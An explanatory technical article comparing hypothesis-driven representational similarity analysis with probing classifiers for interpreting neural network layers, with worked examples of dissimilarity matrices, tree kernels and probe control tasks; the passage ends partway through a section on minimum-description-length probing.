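# Hypothesis-driven representational similarity analysis as an alternative to probing classifiers

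## What do a probe and a hypothesis matrix each test?

Hypothesis-driven representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for finding out what a layer of a neural network encodes. A researcher writes down how dissimilar each pair of inputs should be if the layer encoded a given structure, such as the distinction between nouns and verbs, then correlates those values with the dissimilarities measured in the layer's activity. A more common tool for this purpose is the probing classifier, or probe, a small model that learns to predict a property of the input from the layer's activity. Neuroscientists developed RSA for brain recordings, and since about 2018 researchers have also used it on language networks.

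### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, when the network processes an input. A *stimulus* is one such input, such as a word, a sentence, a sound clip, an image, or a trial of some task. The *representation* of a stimulus at a given layer is the vector of that layer's activations for it. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, every word of a sentence has a representation of 768 numbers at each layer. Nobody can identify a part of speech or a syntax tree just by looking at these numbers, so researchers need an indirect method to find them.

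Probes, also called diagnostic models or diagnostic classifiers, are the most widespread such method, according to *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019). The researcher collects stimuli with known labels, such as words tagged as noun or verb, and records the layer's representation of each. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The researcher trains the probe by fitting the weights to the labels on one part of the stimuli, then scores its accuracy on the rest. If the score is high, the property is *linearly decodable* from the layer.

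A probe needs to be scored on stimuli that were not used to train it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, point out that when data are noisy and there are more measured units than stimuli, some linear rule is sure to separate the training stimuli perfectly, even if the activity carries no information about the labels. This applies to a probe with 768 weights and 500 training words, so its accuracy on those words is not evidence that the labels are encoded.

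### The matrix method in four steps

The researcher first chooses stimuli, which can be almost anything as long as a theory predicts how they relate to each other. Chrupała and Alishahi used English sentences and small arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)–(3+7)), whose structure and value are known exactly. The number of stimuli is limited in practice because *N* stimuli make *N*(*N*−1)/2 pairs. For one of their analyses of English vocabulary in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) had 21,500 usable words, which would make about 231 million pairs. They sampled 3,000 words, or about 4.5 million pairs, and repeated the sampling five times to check that the result was stable.

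The next step is to compute the layer's *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM), a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between the layer's representations of two stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists popular measures, including Euclidean distance and correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between the two vectors). Chrupała and Alishahi used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. The choice of measure can matter, but it doesn't always. Papadimitriou and Prince reran their analyses of word meaning with two other measures and got nearly identical results.

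In the third step, the researcher writes a *hypothesis matrix* without using the network. This is a table of the same shape, containing the dissimilarities expected if the layer encoded only the structure in question. For parts of speech, Papadimitriou and Prince put 0 where two words share a part of speech and 1 where they do not. The cells can also hold graded values or distances between whole syntax trees.

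Finally the researcher correlates the two tables, cell by cell. Both are symmetric, since dog–cat is the same pair as cat–dog, and both have zeros along the diagonal, where each stimulus meets itself. So only the cells above the diagonal enter the calculation. If $d_{ij}$ is the layer's dissimilarity between stimuli *i* and *j*, and $h_{ij}$ the hypothesis's, then the *RSA score* with Pearson's coefficient is

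$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(h_{ij}-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(h_{ij}-\bar h)^2}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pairs. No step fits any weights. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, accordingly list RSA as needing no training data, provided that the hypothesis is fixed in advance.

### Four words, worked through

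Suppose a layer gives these dissimilarities between the stimuli *dog*, *cat*, *run* and *walk*, measured as squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences on each unit). *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) lists this measure among the current standard choices.

| Pair | Layer | Part-of-speech hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
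| dog–cat | 1 | 0 |
| run–walk | 2 | 0 |
| dog–run | 5 | 1 |
| dog–walk | 6 | 1 |
| cat–run | 6 | 1 |
| cat–walk | 5 | 1 |

The average distance is 1.5 between words in the same class and 5.5 between words in different classes. The formula's numerator is 5.33 and its denominator is 5.52, so *r* is about 0.97. It is below 1 because the layer's distances vary in ways the hypothesis doesn't predict. *Run* and *walk* are further apart than *dog* and *cat*, and the four cross-class pairs are not all equally far apart.

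The score depends on the correlation coefficient. Spearman's rank correlation on the same six pairs gives 0.85, while Kendall's τ_A gives 0.53. τ_A takes all pairs of values and subtracts the share that the two tables order oppositely from the share that they order alike. No layer could score above 0.53 against this hypothesis, because so many of its values are tied. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations in general because a hypothesis seldom predicts more than the order of the dissimilarities. They recommend τ_A in particular when a coarse hypothesis with many ties is compared with a finer one. A score of 0.5 in one study and 0.9 in another may therefore differ because of the coefficient or the ties, rather than because of the layers.

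What would a probe do with the same four words? It works on the representations themselves, so the example needs some. Three units are enough to produce the distances in the table: let *dog* have the activations (0, 0, 0), *cat* (1, 0, 0), *run* (0, 2.24, 0) and *walk* (1, 2.01, 0.97). Suppose a part-of-speech probe trains on *dog* and *run*, with their labels. The simplest linear rule cuts halfway between them, at 1.12 on the second unit. *Cat* then falls on the noun side and *walk* on the verb side, so the probe scores two out of two. (Real studies use far more words; the logic is the same.)

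An arbitrary property, whether the word contains the letter *a*, is also linearly decodable, because the first unit is 1 for *cat* and *walk* and 0 for *dog* and *run*. A probe trained on *dog* and *cat* classifies *run* and *walk* correctly. A probe trained on *dog* and *walk* gets the other two words wrong, since that pair also differs in part of speech, but the two properties do not coincide like this in a training set of realistic size. The hypothesis matrix for the letter has 0 for dog–run and cat–walk and 1 everywhere else, and its correlation with the layer's matrix is −0.30.

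The letter example also shows why the calculation has to leave out the diagonal. Each word is identical to itself, so every dissimilarity matrix has zeros there. Including those four zeros would have given the letter a score of +0.40, and the two matrices would have seemed to agree only because they share them.

### Two questions about one layer

In the example, the same layer supports perfect probes for both part of speech and the letter *a*, but the RSA scores are 0.97 for part of speech and −0.30 for the letter. These results are compatible because a probe tests whether a property can be read out of the representations, while an RSA score measures how far the property organises the distances between stimuli. Part of speech organises those distances and the letter hardly does, because the letter contributes at most 1 to any squared distance, whereas part of speech contributes 4 or 5.

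Chrupała and Alishahi make much the same distinction and illustrate it with sentence length. A probe may recover a sentence's length from its representation with high accuracy, but the dissimilarities between representations may correlate only weakly with a matrix of length differences, because the representations may also encode much besides length. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe the difference geometrically. Each representation is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A linear probe projects all the points onto the single line that best shows the property and ignores variation in other directions, whereas a dissimilarity matrix combines variation in all directions.

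The layer's matrix still contains the information about the letter. The six distances determine the positions of the four words, except for any shift, rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement, and a linear probe could work just as well on a rotated copy. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen state the general result for brain data: if the noise is the same in every direction and for every stimulus, the Euclidean distance matrix determines how well any property can be decoded. The information is lost at the fourth step, when the correlation reduces the agreement between the two tables to one number, and everything in the layer that the hypothesis leaves out counts against it.

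A middling RSA score is hard to interpret on its own because a hypothesis matrix describes a layer that encodes only one thing, and no interesting layer does that. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, say that such extreme hypotheses are almost certainly wrong. They compare these hypotheses with each other, testing whether BERT's representation of a verb fits better with a hypothesis about the verb's subject or one about another noun in the sentence. Papadimitriou and Prince likewise do not expect high absolute values from their part-of-speech matrix, because a high value would mean that the representations encode little besides part of speech. They compare scores across hypotheses or across stages of training.

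A probe can decode the category of a photographed scene from a recording of brain activity without showing what makes the decoding possible. The activity may reflect the category itself or a simpler visual feature that happens to differ between categories. Hypothesis matrices can help distinguish these explanations. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a study of magnetic recordings from the brain, points out this limitation of decoding and uses model matrices to address it. One matrix holds the differences between the images' spatial frequency spectra (roughly, how much fine and coarse detail each image has), and others hold differences in category, so the explanations can be compared by how well they account for the same recorded distances.

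Researchers use the word "encodes" in answering both questions, which hides the difference between them. In the practice that Chrupała and Alishahi describe, a layer "encodes" a property if a simple model can predict the property from the layer. Lepori and McCoy stipulate that a model "encodes" an aspect of context if its representations correlate better with the matching hypothesis than with a null hypothesis built from a random noun. The toy layer encodes the letter *a* by the first definition, but its score of −0.30 doesn't support that claim under the second.

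### Where the method comes from

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method to test computational models of vision against brain activity. Nobody knows which unit in a model should correspond to which voxel (a small cube of tissue) in a brain scan. A dissimilarity matrix avoids this problem because its rows and columns are stimuli, so a matrix from a scan can be compared with one from a model if the brain and the model processed the same images. The paper related scans of two visual areas, early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to models of widely varying complexity. Van den Bosch and colleagues trace the underlying idea further back, to psychologists who mapped mental representations from people's similarity judgments and to the proposal that relations among representations mirror relations among the things represented.

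Representational similarity analysis was designed from the start to allow comparison with theory. A linguistic theory has no units, but it can still predict how dissimilar each pair of stimuli should be, and a matrix of these predictions can be compared with measured dissimilarities. Nili and colleagues call any such comparison matrix a "model RDM" (representational dissimilarity matrix), whether it comes from a conceptual hypothesis (for example, that stimuli sharing a semantic feature should be close), from people's behaviour, or from the hidden layer of a neural network.

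That breadth has a drawback, because it puts two rather different kinds of study under one name. The early studies of language networks that Chrupała and Alishahi cite, from 2018 and 2019, correlated one network's matrix with another's. Their own paper replaced the second network with syntax trees. Papadimitriou and Prince do both and give each its own name. They took 153 snapshots from successive points in the training of Pythia-12B, an open language model whose developers published its intermediate states. In "hypothesis-driven RSA", they correlated the word distances in each snapshot with tables built from dictionaries, grammatical annotations and human similarity ratings. In "convergence RSA", they correlated each snapshot with the final one.

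A high correlation with the final snapshot shows that the words are already arranged roughly as they will be at the end. It doesn't show what the arrangement represents, and the representations of two networks can correlate closely for reasons no one has identified. A person specifies the content of a hypothesis matrix, so a correlation with it can be evidence about what the layer encodes.

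## How is a hypothesis turned into a dissimilarity matrix?

A theory about a layer usually describes each stimulus individually, for example by a part of speech, a number or a syntax tree. A hypothesis matrix needs a dissimilarity for each pair of stimuli, so the researcher has to choose a rule for computing dissimilarities from these descriptions. The rule may add assumptions that are not part of the theory. If the RSA score is low, the layer may lack the hypothesized structure, or the rule may have assigned the wrong dissimilarities.

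### Classes and overlapping labels

If each stimulus *i* belongs to a class $c_i$, the simplest rule is

$$h_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c_i=c_j\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The part-of-speech matrix for *dog*, *cat*, *run* and *walk* followed this rule. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to a pattern-completion task in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*. They gave eight language models 400 sequences of words, 50 for each of eight abstract patterns such as ABCAABCA, where each letter stands for a word. In the matrix, two sequences get 0 if they share a pattern, even if their words differ, and 1 otherwise.

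This coding implies that all members of a class have the same representation and that all classes are equally far apart. Suppose a layer gives two common nouns one representation, two names another and two verbs a third. The nouns are at distance 1 from the names, and both are at distance 5 from the verbs. The layer separates the three classes perfectly, but its Pearson correlation with the 0/1 matrix is only 0.66, because the hypothesis puts nouns as far from names as from verbs. Similarly, Pinier and colleagues' matrix puts ABCDDCBA no closer to ABCDEEDC, which also contains a mirrored run, than to ABCAABCA, so a researcher who thinks symmetry matters would need a different matrix.

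Some stimuli belong to more than one class. Papadimitriou and Prince counted a word under every part of speech it was tagged with at least five times in an annotated corpus. If *walk* qualifies as both a noun and a verb, it is at distance 0 from both *dog* and *bring*, while *dog* and *bring* are at distance 1. No three points can have these distances, but the matrix can still be used because adding a constant to every cell doesn't change the correlation. Adding 1 gives distances of 1, 1 and 2, which three points can have.

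Arbitrary groups of words might also correlate with a layer to some extent. To check this, Papadimitriou and Prince built a control matrix for their hypothesis about VerbNet, a database that sorts verbs by the arguments they take. The control had the same number of classes as VerbNet, with the same number of words in each, but they picked the words at random.

When each stimulus has several labels, the matrix can count how many of them two stimuli share. With *m* features $f_1,\dots,f_m$,

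$$h_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}[f_k(i)=f_k(j)]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two stimuli agree on feature *k* and 0 if they don't. Take number and tense as the features. *The dog runs* and *the dogs run* agree on tense only, so their dissimilarity is 0.5, while *the dog runs* and *the dogs ran* agree on neither and get 1. The same formula works for latent factors, meaning the settings from which an experimenter generated the stimuli, such as the shape and position of an object in an artificial image.

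Dividing by *m* gives every feature the same weight, which is again an assumption. Papadimitriou and Prince used unequal weights when they combined parts of speech with tags from Wiktionary, such as *transitive* or *informal*. Two words get 0 if they share both, 0.25 if they share only the part of speech and 0.5 if they share only a tag. They describe the scheme as a heuristic. Changing 0.25 to 0.4 would not change their scores, because they used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities, but it would change a Pearson correlation. Treating words that share a part of speech as more similar than words that share a tag affects both coefficients.

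### Numbers

For a numerical property *v*, the dissimilarity between two items is usually the absolute difference, $h_{ij}=|v_i-v_j|$. Chrupała and Alishahi built two such matrices for arithmetic expressions, one from their values and one from the depths of their syntax trees. The expressions 7, (6+2) and ((6+2)–(3+7)) have the values 7, 8 and 8, because arithmetic in this language is modulo 10 and 3+7 makes 0. Each level of brackets adds one level to the tree. The second and third expressions therefore differ by 0 in value and 1 in depth, and the first and third by 1 in value and 2 in depth.

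The absolute difference places the stimuli on a straight line, which isn't always the obvious shape. In arithmetic modulo 10, 9 and 0 are neighbours, since 9+1 makes 0, but their absolute difference is 9, the largest possible. A researcher who expected the layer to arrange the values in a circle would use the smaller of $|v_i-v_j|$ and $10-|v_i-v_j|$, which is 1 for this pair. The line is the more natural guess for one of Chrupała and Alishahi's networks, which was trained with a squared-error loss to output the value, so answering 0 instead of 9 was the worst possible mistake.

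The researcher also chooses the scale on which to measure differences. Papadimitriou and Prince measured differences in word frequency both by rank and by raw count. The most frequent word and the third most frequent are 2 apart by rank but 2.3 billion apart by count, so a few very common words dominate the raw-count matrix.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, a preprint, compared five matrices for the same written numbers. He wanted to know whether language models place numbers along a smooth scale or separate them at the points where they gain a digit. With $b_{ij}=1$ if two numbers have different digit counts and 0 otherwise, his five rules give the following values for four pairs. (The logarithms here are natural ones, and γ, the strength of the multiplicative effect, is 1.)

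| Rule | 4–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Logarithmic: $\lvert\log x_i-\log x_j\rvert$ | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Category: $b_{ij}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic plus step: $\lvert\log x_i-\log x_j\rvert+b_{ij}$ | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic times factor: $\lvert\log x_i-\log x_j\rvert\,(1+\gamma b_{ij})$ | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

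The choice among these rules can change the result even with a rank correlation, because the rules order the pairs differently. For example, the pair 9–10 is the closest of the four under the logarithmic rule and the furthest apart once the step is added.

The size of the step is also part of the hypothesis. Cacioli fixed it at 1 instead of fitting it to the models. His numbers ran from 4 to 20, and the largest logarithmic difference between two numbers with the same digit count is 0.81, for 4 and 9. The smallest value across the boundary, including the step, is 1.11, for 9 and 10. A step of 1 therefore amounts to the strong claim that every pair across the boundary is further apart than every pair on one side of it. If the step were 0.5, the numbers 9 and 10 would be 0.61 apart, closer than 4 and 9. As a control, Cacioli also put a boundary at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

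The distance measure used on the layer's activations must be sensitive to the structure the hypothesis predicts. If a layer encoded a quantity only in the length of its vectors, cosine distances would not reflect it, however good the hypothesis was.

### Strings

For sequences of symbols, the standard measure is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, used it to test whether speech networks encode the phonemes (distinctive speech sounds) of an utterance. As longer utterances leave room for more edits, they divided by the length of the longer string:

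$$h_{ij}=\frac{\text{Lev}(s_i,s_j)}{\max(|s_i|,|s_j|)}$$

*Cat* and *bat* have three phonemes each and differ in one, so their dissimilarity is 1/3. *Cat* and *cats* also differ by one edit, but the longer word has four phonemes, so their dissimilarity is 1/4. *Cat* and *tack* contain the same three phonemes in a different order, and turning one into the other takes two edits, so their dissimilarity is 2/3. A layer that encoded which phonemes occur but not their order would fit this matrix badly.

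Edit distance also uses 0/1 coding for individual sounds, because every substitution counts the same. *Pat* is as far from *bat* as from *sat*, although *p* and *b* differ only in voicing. A phonetician could write a different matrix by making substitutions between similar sounds count for less. For representations of single moments of speech, where there is no string to edit, Chrupała and colleagues applied the 0/1 rule directly, based on whether the two moments belonged to the same phoneme.

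The same stimuli can be used to test both a string hypothesis and a numerical one. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) constructed triples of numbers on which the two disagree, such as 331, 231 and 357. As strings, 331 is closer to 231, which differs from it by one substitution, than to 357, which differs by two. As magnitudes, 331 and 357 are closer. For most of this work, the dissimilarities came from asking six language models to rate how similar two numbers were, so they describe the models' answers rather than a layer, but the hypothesis matrices would be the same in either case. A fitted combination of edit distance and logarithmic distance explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference reduced this to 57%.

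### Spaces that already have distances

Some hypotheses can be expressed in an existing space where distances are already defined. For example, CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distances correspond to perceived differences. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used it to test whether language models trained only on text arrange colour words as people perceive the colours. The stimuli were 18 common English colour terms. To give each term a single point in the space, the researchers averaged the positions of the colour chips that 51 people had called by that term.

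They then converted the distance between two terms into a similarity with a formula from the psychology of categorisation. As a dissimilarity it is

$$h_{ij}=1-\exp(-c\,d_{ij}^2)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the colour space and *c* is 0.001. A distance of 10 gives 0.10, a distance of 50 gives 0.92, and a distance of 100 gives almost exactly 1. The curve expresses the assumption that beyond a certain distance two colours just look entirely different, and moving them further apart makes no difference. However, Abdou and colleagues scored the match with Kendall's τ, and the formula never changes which of two pairs is further apart. They would have got the same scores from the raw distances. With Pearson's correlation the assumption would have counted.

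If no ready-made space exists, the researcher can build one by giving each stimulus a *stand-in vector* that contains only the hypothesised information. The hypothesis matrix holds the distances between these vectors. Lepori and McCoy built their hypotheses about BERT's verbs this way, using GloVe, a published set of 300-number word vectors in which words with related meanings tend to be close. For the subject hypothesis, they joined the vectors of each sentence's verb and subject into one vector of 600 numbers. The dissimilarity of two sentences was 1 minus the Spearman correlation between their joined vectors.

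One of their sentences was *The doctors by the cars are ugly*. Under the subject hypothesis, it has the same stand-in vector as *The doctors by the trees are ugly*, because both join *are* to *doctors*, so the dissimilarity between the two is 0. The rival hypothesis joins *are* to the other noun, so the dissimilarity depends on how far apart *cars* and *trees* are in GloVe. The null hypothesis uses a random noun that doesn't occur in the sentence.

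Two assumptions come with this construction. Half of each vector describes the verb and half a noun, and Lepori and McCoy say that it would be surprising if BERT used exactly that proportion. They included the verb because BERT's representation of *is* or *are* very likely depends heavily on which of the two it is. All three hypotheses contain the same exaggeration, so the comparison between them remains fair. The effect of joining is easiest to see with squared Euclidean distance, where the dissimilarities of the two parts simply add up:

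$$h_{ij}=\lVert \mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v}_j\rVert^2+\lVert \mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2$$

Here **v** is the verb's vector and **s** the subject's. Multiplying **s** by 2 would make differences between subjects count four times as much.

The hypothesis also assumes that the layer spaces nouns as GloVe does. Suppose that *doctors*, *nurses* and *cars* had the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The squared distance between *doctors* and *nurses* is 1, and between *doctors* and *cars* it is 9, so the hypothesis includes a claim about which nouns are similar in meaning. A layer that tracked subjects but spaced them differently would score lower. The alternative is one-hot coding, which gives each noun its own position in the vector, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. All different nouns are then equally far apart, as in the 0/1 coding of classes. Lepori and McCoy preferred GloVe because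 it allows finer distinctions.

### Syntax trees

Syntax trees are harder to compare than labels or numbers because their parts can match in many combinations. Chrupała and Alishahi measured the similarity of two trees with a *tree kernel*, which counts the fragments they share. Collins and Duffy (2001) developed this method in *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language* to help a parser choose among candidate trees for a sentence.

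The tree for *the apple* has a noun-phrase node (NP) at the top. Below it are a determiner node (D) and a noun node (N), and below those are the two words. A node together with its children forms a rule, so this tree consists of the rules NP → D N, D → *the* and N → *apple*. A fragment is any connected piece of the tree that has more than one node and doesn't break up a rule. A piece with NP and D but no N is therefore not a fragment. *The apple* has six fragments:

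- D with *the*
- N with *apple*
- NP with D and N, but no words
- NP with D and N, and *the*
- NP with D and N, and *apple*
- NP with D and N, and both words

Listing fragments soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the tree. *Jeff ate the apple*, the sentence from which Collins and Duffy took the phrase, already has 53. Their method gets the total without a list. For a node $t$ in a tree $T$ and a node $u$ in a tree $U$, let $C(t,u)$ be the number of shared fragments that have these nodes at the top. Then

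$$C(t,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the rules at } t \text{ and } u \text{ differ}\\ \lambda & \text{if the rules match and both nodes are directly above words}\\ \lambda\prod_{j}\bigl(1+C(\text{ch}_j(t),\text{ch}_j(u))\bigr) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{ch}_j(n)$ is the *j*-th child of node *n*. With the discount λ set to 1, this is a plain count. The last line works because a shared fragment can do one of two things at each child. It can stop there, which accounts for the 1, or continue with any of the fragments that the two children share, which accounts for the *C*. The choices at different children are independent, so their numbers multiply. The kernel adds up the results for all pairs of nodes:

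$$K(T,U)=\sum_{t\in T}\,\sum_{u\in U}C(t,u)$$

When we compare *the apple* with itself, the D nodes contribute 1, the N nodes contribute 1, and the NP nodes contribute (1+1)(1+1) = 4. The total is 6, as in the list. When we compare *the apple* with *the pear*, the D nodes contribute 1, but the N nodes contribute 0 because N → *apple* and N → *pear* are different rules. The NP nodes have the same rule and contribute (1+1)(1+0) = 2, for a total of 3.

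Large trees have more fragments to share, so the raw count depends heavily on size. Collins and Duffy therefore suggest a normalised version, which Chrupała and Alishahi subtract from 1 to get a dissimilarity:

$$K'(T,U)=\frac{K(T,U)}{\sqrt{K(T,T)\,K(U,U)}},\qquad h_{TU}=1-K'(T,U)$$

*The pear* also scores 6 with itself. The normalised similarity of the two phrases is thus 3/√(6×6) = 0.5, and so is their dissimilarity.

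But the two phrases have the same syntax, so the whole dissimilarity comes from the nouns. If the trees include words, a layer that encoded only which words a sentence contains could correlate with the "syntactic" hypothesis. Chrupała and Alishahi prevented this in their English sentences by replacing every word with the placeholder X. Both phrases then have the rules NP → D N, D → X and N → X. They share all six fragments, so their normalised similarity is 1 and their dissimilarity is 0. The words can stay if the hypothesis is about both syntax and vocabulary.

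The discount λ reduces the weight of large fragments. A fragment made of *k* rules counts as $\lambda^k$, so with λ = 0.5 a single rule counts 1/2 and the complete eight-rule tree of *Jeff ate the apple* counts 1/256. Collins and Duffy introduced it because a tree's count with itself was extremely large, while two different trees typically had a count of around 100. After normalisation, that leaves most pairs of different trees with similarities near 0, and the matrix says little more than whether two trees are identical. A lower λ gives partial matches more weight. Its effect on normalised similarity is visible even in small phrases:

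| Pair | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the apple* – *the pear*, with words | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| *the apple* – *the ripe apple*, words replaced by X | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

As λ approaches 0, only single rules count, and the kernel no longer measures how they fit together. At λ = 1, the matching is strict. The second pair also shows how much the kernel depends on the definition of a rule. Adding one adjective changes NP → D N to NP → D A N. The kernel treats these as completely different rules, so the two phrases share only the fragments D → X and N → X.

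The choice of λ can determine whether a correlation appears. Chrupała and Alishahi used both 1 and 0.5 on the same 2,002 English sentences. Word counts for each sentence, which ignore word order, correlated at 0.18 with the matrix for λ = 0.5 and at −0.01 with the matrix for λ = 1. A study that reports only one value of λ has tested only one version of the syntactic hypothesis.

The last step, converting similarity to dissimilarity, can also be done in other ways. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) uses $\sqrt{2-2K'}$, which is the Euclidean distance between the two trees' lists of fragment counts after scaling both lists to length 1. For *the apple* and *the pear*, this gives 1, which is 71% of its maximum of 1.41, whereas $1-K'$ gives 50% of its maximum. Both formulas put the pairs in the same order, so a rank correlation would not change, but the Pearson correlation that Chrupała and Alishahi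 used would.

*Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) uses two other kernels to compare a tree of languages derived from a language model with a reference tree of language families. The subtree kernel counts the local groups that match exactly, with the same members in the same arrangement. The path kernel counts shared paths from the root to individual languages, and so measures whether the broad families contain the right narrower ones. A model that got the large families right but misplaced languages within them would score higher on the path kernel than on the subtree kernel.

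### Distances within one tree

The tree kernel treats whole sentences as the stimuli and needs a tree for each. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer encodes the structure *of* a sentence can instead take its words as the stimuli and use their distances in a single tree. This usually means a dependency tree, which links each word directly to the word it depends on. The hypothesis is then

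$$h_{ij}=\text{number of links on the path from word } i \text{ to word } j$$

In *Jeff ate the apple*, both *Jeff* and *apple* depend on *ate*, and *the* depends on *apple*. The path from *Jeff* to *apple* has two links, and the path from *Jeff* to *the* has three, even though *the* comes before *apple* in the sentence. These path lengths are the dissimilarities in the matrix, so every link counts equally, whether it joins a verb to its subject or a noun to its article.

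The two constructions can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. Sentence representations might cluster by type of tree even if the distances between word representations within each sentence did not match the distances in its tree, or the reverse. Each sentence also yields few path distances, six for a sentence of four words, so a researcher has to combine results from many sentences. Path distance also overlaps with a much simpler hypothesis, the number of positions between two words. The two correlate at 0.40 in the example sentence.

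Structural probes, which Hewitt and Manning introduced to reconstruct syntax trees from a model's representations, learn a transformation of the layer that brings its distances closer to these path lengths. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that how far apart related words are in the sentence is one of two factors that predict most of the variation in how well the probes do on different syntactic relations.

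## Which problems of trained probes does the method avoid, and which does it share?

A structural probe, like every probe, has weights fitted to labelled examples. Most objections to probing stem from this training, because the probe's accuracy on new words may depend on its training as well as on the layer. A hypothesis matrix needs no training, so it avoids some of these objections, but others apply to it in a different form.

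### Has the probe learned the task itself?

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the layer may represent parts of speech, or it may only encode each word's identity while the probe memorises a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a *control task* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the real task's 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. *Run*, for example, might always count as a preposition. A network can't have learned these tags from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word, which it can do only for words in its training set. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

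Hewitt and Liang used newspaper text and ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two contextual layers on top of a layer of word embeddings. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have a hidden layer of their own. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
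| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the largest can memorise almost any set of labels. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not help and slightly lowered the largest probe's selectivity, to 4.1. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second contextual layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

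Researchers disagree about whether high selectivity shows that a representation really encodes a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still treats it as a sign that it does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They add that a control task removes ambiguity, because *love* can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the measure seems to fail. A probe that worked by prompting the language model got 74.5% of the random tags right, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The random tags are more closely related to the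 representations than they seem, since any representation that identifies the word also determines its tag.

Researchers still use control tasks and can tailor them to a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat this control by an average of 0.28, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

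RSA trains no weights that could store a tag for each word. The words *dog*, *cat*, *run* and *walk* can be split into two pairs in three ways. In the toy layer, the split by part of speech scores 0.97, the split by whether the word contains the letter *a* scores −0.30, and the remaining split scores −0.66. These scores average 0, so an arbitrary labelling has no built-in advantage.

This holds only if each word occurs once. Suppose each word occurs twice and the layer gives both occurrences the same representation. Any hypothesis that labels words consistently then correctly predicts four distances of zero, and the average score of the three splits rises to 0.30. A matrix of random tags can therefore correlate with a layer in running text, for the same reason that a linear probe can get 71% of the random tags right. The researcher can avoid the problem by using each word once, or measure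 it by also scoring a random-tag matrix.

### How much effort does the probe need?

Two probes with the same accuracy may have reached it in very different ways. Accuracy also varies with settings unrelated to the layer. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four such settings: the optimiser, the regularisation, the stopping point of training and the split into training and test data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it.

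They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct tag a probability of *p*, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A tag with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 10% takes 3.3, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it have to be counted too.

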